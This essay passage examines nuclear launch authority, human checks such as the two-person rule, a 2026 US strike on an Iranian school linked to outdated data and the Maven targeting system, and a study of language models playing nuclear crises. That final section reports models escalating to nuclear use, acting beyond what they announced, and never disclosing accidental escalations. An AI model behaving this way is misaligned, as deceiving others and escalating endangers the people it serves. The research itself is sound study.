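The evidence for this account is weaker than its fame suggests. Savitsky died without speaking publicly about it. Arkhipov, the only other known eyewitness to the exchange, never said that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he left out his own part. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and then treated the situation as war. But Arkhipov had a reason to say little, because he thought the journalist who broke the story in 1995 was trying to defame Soviet commanders. Three other crew members reported the order, but none had witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not aboard. A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. The archive takes this as a sign that they wanted to keep it secret,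 but the omission could also mean that less happened than people later remembered.

The witnesses also disagree about when Savitsky gave the order. Vadim Orlov, who led the B-59's radio-intercept team, placed it earlier, while the submarine was still submerged and the charges were exploding around it. In his version, Savitsky controlled his anger after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Popular retellings add a vote, absent from the archive's reconstruction, in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov refused.

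The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides are a better example than the B-59 of two officers judging the same information differently, since they saw much the same data and only one of them fired. Many people cite the B-59, but if Ketov is right, Arkhipov could see the signals and Savitsky could not. If Orlov is right, the two did have the same information, but Savitsky also reached the right decision once he had talked to the others.

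The B-59 is better evidence that a second person can correct a frightened one, but it also shows how much luck that may take. Arkhipov was the brigade's only chief of staff, so the other three submarines sailed without him. If the stairway had been clear, Savitsky might have gone below before Arkhipov could call him back. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported in 2002 that Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said Arkhipov "saved the world". That is probably an overstatement, because the crew would still have had to prepare and fire the torpedo, and President Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. But a nuclear attack on American warships that night would have made a wider war much more likely.

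### Who can order an American launch

A US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to President Truman, who wanted a safeguard against poor judgement in the armed forces. Truman had played little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he barred further atomic attacks without his permission. Nuclear weapons had no locks at the time, and in 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

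Defenders of presidential launch authority now value it mainly for speed. Some analysts think a president facing an incoming attack would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024).

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds communications equipment and a list of prepared attacks. The president also has a card, the "biscuit", with a code that proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. Officers at the Pentagon's command centre could, within a minute, check the code and send the crews an encrypted order containing the codes that unlock the missiles. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about 15, and none can be recalled after launch.

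| Who | Role | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| President | Chooses the attack and gives the order | Can decide not to give it |
| Defense secretary and other advisers | Give advice, if the president wants it and can reach them | No veto |
| Senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command | Confirm the president's identity and pass on the order | Can ask questions and must refuse an illegal order |
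| Launch crews | Check the order's codes and launch | Must refuse an illegal order, but cannot tell whether it is one |

Missile crews are a very weak check on the president because few of them need to comply for a launch to go ahead. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch, so four of the five would have to refuse to prevent it. If, for illustration, each crew independently had a 10% chance of refusing, refusals would stop about one launch in 2,200. Even with a 50% chance, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. The voting rule helps the squadron retaliate after an enemy has destroyed some of its launch centres.

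The better check on a launch order is higher in the chain of command. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly called for a nuclear attack, the officers who took the call should ask why. He thought it implausible, though possible in theory, that they would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to a changed order than to a refusal.

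Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, is more worried about a president who behaves erratically during a war, because it would then be easier to argue that an attack was legal. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver is probably right that this is the greater danger. Asking why the president wants to discuss nuclear weapons is a good safeguard in peacetime, but in a war against a nuclear power the reason would already be obvious.

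### Nixon and Schlesinger in 1974

In the summer of 1974, President Nixon was facing impeachment and drinking too much. The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025) reports that he told two members of Congress he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead". The account comes from one of them, Charles Rose. TIME's version gives the figure as 70 million. Nixon was probably describing the burden of his office, not making a threat.

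James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, reportedly told the armed forces to clear some presidential orders, especially nuclear ones, with him or Henry Kissinger. Many writers, including Knight-Boyle, treat this as fact, but the evidence is weak. Two weeks after Nixon resigned, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had kept a close watch on military orders, and President Ford was stunned to learn that Schlesinger himself was their source, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*. In a 1991 interview with the Pentagon's historians, Schlesinger said that any White House order that did not come through him was to be "sent to me directly and not to be acted upon", but the words the historians quote do not mention nuclear weapons.

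Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, rejected the whole story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no documents or officials to support it, and the retired officers he had interviewed were indignant at the suggestion that they needed such an instruction. Poole (2015) records in *The Decline of Détente* that Ford was also assured that Schlesinger had taken no such measures. History News Network's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* contends that most historians believe the story, and suggests that nobody would have written down such an order. This is a fair reply to Kutler, but it leaves Schlesinger's word as almost the only evidence. Schlesinger probably did give some spoken instruction about orders that bypassed him, but there is much less reason to think that it covered a nuclear launch.

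Even if the whole story is true, the instruction was a poor safeguard. Officers would have had no duty to obey it over an order from the president, and Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly told officers to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. Milley later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command. Such informal checks depend on the judgment of the officials who improvise them, and a less sensible defense secretary could use the same method to obstruct a lawful order.

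### Launch authority in the hands of commanders

For decades, presidents also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 also let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. The country had poor communications and almost no early warning, so without delegation it might not have been able to respond at all.

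In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. Until 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance went further and called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever was responsible, if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The United States therefore had something like a dead hand operated by people before the Soviet Union began to design Perimeter.

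President Johnson revised those orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting on the subject urged him to. Later presidents took back more of the authority. The commander of NORAD could still use low-yield nuclear weapons in some defensive emergencies until 1992, and some submarine crews could physically launch missiles on their own until 1997. Kehler attributes the withdrawal of authority to a gradual recognition that the risks outweighed the benefits, though better communications and warning also made it easier.

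This history counts against the strongest form of the poor-judgement reply, because leaders did give up a dangerous arrangement, though it took them more than 35 years. Schwartz and Horowitz see delegating a launch to an officer as closely related to delegating it to a machine, since either can make a threat more believable. An officer can at least notice that the situation differs from the one the instructions were written for.

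### Failings among presidents and crews

Presidents' launch authorisation codes have not always been kept safe. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the trousers that held his code card, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. These lapses were more likely to delay a launch than to cause one. Illness, drink and strong medication are more worrying because they affect judgement, and several presidents have had at least one of these problems.

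The people who look after the weapons have also sometimes performed badly. In January 2014 the US Air Force said it had implicated 92 of about 190 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in cheating on a monthly proficiency test. Some had shared answers, and others had known about it and said nothing. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, blamed pressure to score 100% when the pass mark was 90%, so the scandal is stronger evidence of dishonesty than of incompetence. In 2007 an Air Force bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing from storage.

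In the best-known recent mistake, a civilian employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button in 2018 and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the error. The armed forces had detected no missile, so the false alarm did not spread to the people who could have retaliated.

### Machines in place of people, or more checks on them

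These human failures can support an argument for machines. Software does not drink, panic, cheat on tests or lose a card in a hospital. It could probably do some nuclear tasks better than people, such as keeping track of where every warhead is. The argument is weaker for the decision to fire. A program on the B-59 with instructions to answer an attack would have had to distinguish explosions, cannon fire and aircraft at 20 metres from an attack. Its programmers would have needed to foresee that evening's events, which Savitsky's superiors evidently failed to do.

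Replacing the launch crews with machines would also leave the president in control of the decision to launch. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told the Senate in 2017 that a president who wanted an unprompted strike would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. A machine that always followed orders would remove the risk of a rogue launch officer, but it would also reliably carry out a reckless president's order.

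Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same failings and want more people to check whoever decides. This view fits the B-59 incident better, since a second officer corrected the first. But it assumes that the extra people can be reached in a crisis and will form their own opinions. The arithmetic of the two-person rule shows how much the second assumption matters.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Suppose that each person makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 times and that both must make it for harm to follow. If their mistakes are independent, the pair fails once in 10,000 times:

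0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that half the time the second person simply follows the first, and otherwise judges independently. The chance that both are wrong is

0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The second person has cut the risk by half, not to a hundredth. Even if the second person follows the first only a tenth of the time, the pair fails about once in 920 times, which is eleven times worse than full independence. Adding a third person who also follows the first half the time would reduce the risk from one in 200 to only about one in 390. Getting the second person always to think independently would help far more.

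The rule also raises the chance of wrongly failing to launch. If each person wrongly fails to act once in 100 times, and either can prevent a launch, the pair will wrongly fail to launch about once in 50 times. Planners who worry about deterrence also care about this error, which helps to explain why two crews out of five are enough to launch.

How independent a check is depends on the mistake it is meant to catch. Two launch officers are a good safeguard against one of them going mad, because both have to turn their keys at the same time. They are almost useless against a mistaken order from above, because they receive the same message, have had the same training and know nothing about the reasons for the order. If one believes it, the other almost certainly will. The Malmstrom scandal suggests that their integrity may not be independent either. If the base had paired its officers at random,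 nearly a quarter of its crews would have consisted of two of the 92 officers implicated.

Locks that need an outside code are more independent because they work whatever the crew believes, but they cannot stop an order that comes with the right code. Comparing satellite and radar data, which exposed the false alarm of 1979, is probably the most independent check on a false warning. But the radars may need about ten minutes after launch to detect a missile, and a president under pressure might not wait that long.

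A defense secretary who had to approve the president's order would be less independent than the title suggests, because the president appoints the secretary. The head of Strategic Command has direct access to warning data and was not chosen for loyalty in an election campaign, but must still obey the president's lawful orders. Arkhipov was a better check than either would be, at least in Ketov's account, because he could see something the captain could not and was senior enough to call the captain back.

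## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and an American target database still listed it as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building's use had changed. Unlike Arkhipov, who was close enough to his captain on the B-59 to call him back, the analyst had entered a note in a computer system that had no link to the target database.

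People approved the target, so they were in the loop. The disagreement is about whether their approval amounted to oversight, and how much the mistake was due to the Maven Smart System, the AI-assisted software they used to plan the strikes.

### The strike and its victims

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, although many news reports call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, reconstructed the morning from witness accounts and Iranian reports. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there before the first missile hit, at about 11:20. A second followed, within a minute according to one teacher. A Red Crescent doctor said this one hit the prayer room, where staff had taken some pupils for protection.

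Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and state media later gave 168. In April the county prosecutor reduced the total to 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, and its figure is probably the best because it identified the victims by name and looked for sources other than the Iranian government.

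A stray missile is unlikely to have hit the school. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images of at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound next door and another on the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

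### How a building gets onto the list

The Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance, according to the former military leaders whom Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, interviewed for the news site Semafor. His account, Newswav's and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* together suggest the following process:

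1. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of possible targets around the world. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and various agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind it current.
2. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that has grown over decades. Military lawyers examine it, and they would remove a known school.
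3. Commanders can ask for target vetting, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images in detail.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

The building had looked like a school for years. According to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers were removed, and it gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink decoration on its walls. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that Google Earth images showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school was also online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

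None of this reached the DIA's main database, known as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies, and at least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to MIDB. Officials reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the entry. Central Command's officers then used the old data to create the strike coordinates, reportedly without checking them against current images. It remains unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

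The label in the database was probably a bigger problem than the age of the satellite images. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The school's walls and entrances had been there for at least two years by then, so a careful reviewer might have recognised a school even in the old images. But reviewers who had been told they were looking at a naval building had little reason to look for a playground.

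### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that Jack Shanahan led before he ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. American forces had far more images than analysts could study. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

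The present Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies which unit is best placed to hit a target and proposes a route and weapons. It can suggest targets and help rank them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, reads and summarises documents for it. Albergotti reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes.

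The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was already on a list people had compiled. Both accounts could be right if the software selected and ranked targets from existing lists. No published evidence shows that Maven or Claude was the first to identify the school as a military site.

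Maven's accuracy is also a weak guide to what happened. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by the Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since then. The test also measured object recognition in images, and nobody seems to have used the software for that at Minab.

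### How the explanation changed

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. Suspicion then turned to AI. The American forces that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January had reportedly used Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) reported that questions about AI were growing after the strike. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer thought Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

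By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated data. Investigators did not yet know how the data had reached Central Command, according to a New York Times report in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it.

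In July, CNN's sources made the more serious accusation that senior commanders had gone ahead despite receiving warnings that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes the report. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the target-development software contained such alerts, and the commanders bypassed them for "expediency".

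Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarises the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives more detail. Erfan is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and his headline overstates the findings he goes on to describe, in which AI is one cause among several:

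- The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 had recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database.
- On the orders of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these offices reviewed the Minab site.
- American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had much less time than in past wars to settle the list, and used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours.
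- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies people have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of fault.

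The reports seem to differ on whether the software warned anyone. CNN's sources describe alerts about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for an alert that never came. The most likely explanation is that the warnings were general. If a large share of the Iranian list was years out of date, a notice about outdated entries would not have singled out the school, and officers in a hurry could easily have treated it as routine.

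Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, who may want to protect their own agencies. Central Command can blame the DIA's data, the DIA can blame commanders who ignored warnings, and both can blame Palantir. The outdated database entry is the best-supported claim because nearly every account includes it and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven has much less support.

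Officials have released little information to settle the matter. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

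In September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026)). The mission considered the Minab strike worse than negligence because, in its view, the United States had attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It found no evidence that the school had a military use. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

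Proving that someone knew of a risk is harder than proving that they made a mistake, and the mission had to judge this without American help because the US government did not answer its three letters. CNN's account of the ignored warnings gives the finding some support. Ynetnews also reports that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. That claim needs confirmation because it fits poorly with the other accounts, in which the school was an old entry on a list.

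### What would have prevented it

With up-to-date data, the school would almost certainly not have been targeted. The military experts Albergotti cites agree that a building identified as a school would have been removed from the target list, and no report suggests that anyone intended to hit a school. Missiles would still have hit the base next door, and they might have hurt people at the school.

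Full staffing would probably have helped, but this is less certain. The database entry had been wrong for years before Hegseth's cuts, when more people were available to notice. The cuts removed a late chance to catch the error. Suppose a team had to check 1,000 targets in the last two days, working 16 hours a day. Ten people would have about 19 minutes for each target, which is enough to look at a recent image and search for the address. One person would have less than two minutes. A real team would not have checked every target, but it seems likely that it would have looked more closely at a base on the edge of a town.

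The same building would have been on the same list without Maven. American forces made this kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government blamed maps and databases that did not show where the embassy had moved. At Minab, Maven probably contributed mainly by making it possible to prepare so many strikes so quickly. It also contributed because some staff at Central Command apparently believed it was checking the data and would catch their errors, although no one had established that it did. The Patriot's designers had made a similar unverified assumption that operators would catch the computer's errors.

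A slower campaign would probably have prevented the strike, if commanders had used the time to act on the warnings. Two of CNN's sources said the rush to provide targets contributed directly to the mistake. More time alone might not have been enough, since earlier reviewers had years and still left the entry unchanged. But even a two-hour delay could have saved most of the victims by chance, because the children were already going home and the building might have been nearly empty by then.

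The United States also chose the pace of the strikes. A Patriot crew has only a minute to act because a missile is coming, but the Americans and Israelis decided when this war would start and how many targets to hit on the first day. They had a military reason to hurry, since surprise wears off and ships can leave port. That reason is weaker for a building, which cannot move. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", and in late November Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

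These answers mostly support the human-decision view. People left the database unrepaired, cut the staff, set the pace and apparently bypassed the warnings, and they could have made any of those decisions differently. The case also supports both halves of the poor-judgement reply, since people removed part of the oversight and seem to have used the rest badly. Jeffrey Ding's argument about acquisition fits this case better than it fit the Tornado, because an obsolete database and its late replacement were a large part of what went wrong. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

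The system view has less evidence behind it, because nobody has shown that the AI made an error of its own. Its best argument is that planning more strikes faster can increase the harm from errors that were in the records long before the software arrived. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of the entries on a target list would endanger civilians by mistake, and that reviewers catch 90% of those. A thousand strikes would then include about one such mistake, and the 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the war would include about 13. If haste reduced the share that reviewers catch to 50%, the figures would rise to five and 65.

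Scale also weakens Albergotti's comparison with self-driving cars. He thinks they have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though the public reacts strongly to each one. AI may well make fewer mistakes per strike than people do, and a system that searched the internet for every address might have saved the school. But if AI halved the rate of mistakes and commanders launched four times as many strikes in response, the number of mistakes would double. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

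### Review that exists on paper

Before the war, the American process put analysts, lawyers, reviewers and a commander between a database entry and a missile. The cuts and the pace left those steps in place but reduced what people could do at each one. Feldstein said that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That isn't the time anyone spent on a target, since many people worked at once and much of the preparation came earlier, but it suggests how little a commander could have known about each.

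Repeated reviews can even make things worse if each reviewer is reassured by the previous one. The lawyers could rely on the analysts, the reviewers on the lawyers, and the commander on all of them, while all of them relied on the same database entry. This is the problem with the two-person rule on a larger scale, since there were many checks but they were not very independent. The analyst's 2019 note was the independent evidence, but it was in the wrong system. In Perrow's terms, the coupling at Minab was tight in only one direction, because the error passed easily from the database to the missile but there was no path for the correction.

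Reporting on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, describes an even more cursory review. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, but officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Analysts could follow that rule and still spend only 20 seconds on each target, so the denial does not fully answer the officers' claim. If the officers are right, Lavender also differs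 from Minab because the machine itself made the doubtful identifications.

Lewis thinks "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The military seems to have done the checking badly too. In the Associated Press's July reconstruction, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had still not begun in early July. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace this stage, because an independent body should examine such a serious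 error.

That argument about who should assign blame is reasonable, but it does not justify keeping the lessons from people who needed them. The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said that the command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

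## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The Minab strike is weak evidence about what an AI system would do if it made the decision itself. Several researchers have tested this by having language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran three models through 21 simulated crises, and they used nuclear weapons in nearly all of the crises. Supporters of the system view can cite this as evidence that the danger lies in the machine, since no person picked the moves. But the models' behaviour also depended heavily on the rules and prompts, which people had written.

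### How the game worked

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran simulated nuclear crises with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in all. The companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

The players led two invented states that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The prompt describes Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and dramatic. Each turn runs as follows:

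1. Each model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Neither side sees the other's choice first.
4. The program gives territory to the side that chose the more forceful action, in proportion to the gap between the two.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. At 125, a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450, it strikes a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. At 850, it threatens to destroy major cities.

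Payne also built accidents into the games. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs above the model's choice, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended. A side won outright once it was five points of territory ahead. Nine of the games had only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won.

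### What the 95% counts

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The headline of King's College London's own release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for signalling, which is much milder. Both statements come from the paper. Both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games, and the number of games in which at least one side reached rung 450, the lowest that involves a nuclear attack, was also 20.

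| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or higher (125+) | 21 of 21 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Battlefield use or higher (450+) | 20 of 21 | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | 16 of 21 | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | Three occasions | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model's percentage is out of the 14 times it played a side, counting both sides of its game against itself. The three models' rates average 76%, which is probably why Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put battlefield use at about 75%. Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below 450, and neither side in it went beyond a nuclear signal in 40 turns.

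Even the figure for battlefield use may be somewhat too high. It includes the rungs at 850 and 950, which are threats, because they are above 450 on the ladder. Payne reports three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games in which nobody used one later, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%. Accidents may also have moved some players above 450, as they did at the top of the ladder.

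Nuclear attacks were also a small share of what the models did. They made about 650 moves. The paper lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of moves. A game counts towards the 95% if either side does this once, and the average game had about 32 moves. As an illustration, if each move independently had only a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the share of such games with at least one attack would be

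1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

The per-game figure still matters more for safety, because one nuclear attack could be enough to start a wider war. But it does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons at nearly every opportunity.

### How the models differed

All-out nuclear war was rare, and only one of the three cases was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports warned of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game, and in the other several battlefield strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident turned into an attack on cities.

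Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. At low levels of the escalation ladder, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a game became more dangerous, it usually did more than it had announced. It often threatened to destroy cities but never went further. Gemini was the hardest to predict, since its actions matched its announcements only half the time.

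GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it rarely escalated and lost all four of its games against the other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline and reached rung 450 in all eight, compared with one of its six appearances without a deadline. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out. That is plausible, though Payne accepts that nobody outside the company can prove it.

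None of the models ever used the escalation ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting positions, in about 7% of moves. After a nuclear move of any kind, whether a signal, a threat or an attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The most worrying result may be how the models handled accidental escalations, which occurred 46 times across 18 of the games. The prompt suggested that models consider telling the opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Engineers testing only their own side's software would miss this problem.

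### The model, the prompt or the game

The rules explain some of this behaviour. Territory decides who wins, and a player who concedes loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much, so it is not very surprising that nobody conceded. The game also has no voters, allies with a veto or cities to rebuild afterwards. In a forum thread nick238 posted about the study, one reader objected that the rules treat ordinary defeat and mutual destruction alike. If so, a player about to lose has little reason to hold back.

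Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Another prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered" when the nation faced annihilation. Readers in the forum thread also found a line in the game's code calling nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools". In reply to general concerns about prompting, Payne says that the models behaved very differently from one another after reading the same text. This is good evidence against the claim that the prompts determined everything, but the prompts could still have made all three models more violent.

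The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, as Payne acknowledges. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the rest, including the first-strike warning and a plot to overthrow the player's government. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding to higher stakes as well as to the deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a cleaner test, with 320 games and four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the researchers told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. When they let the models communicate, 42.5% of games did.

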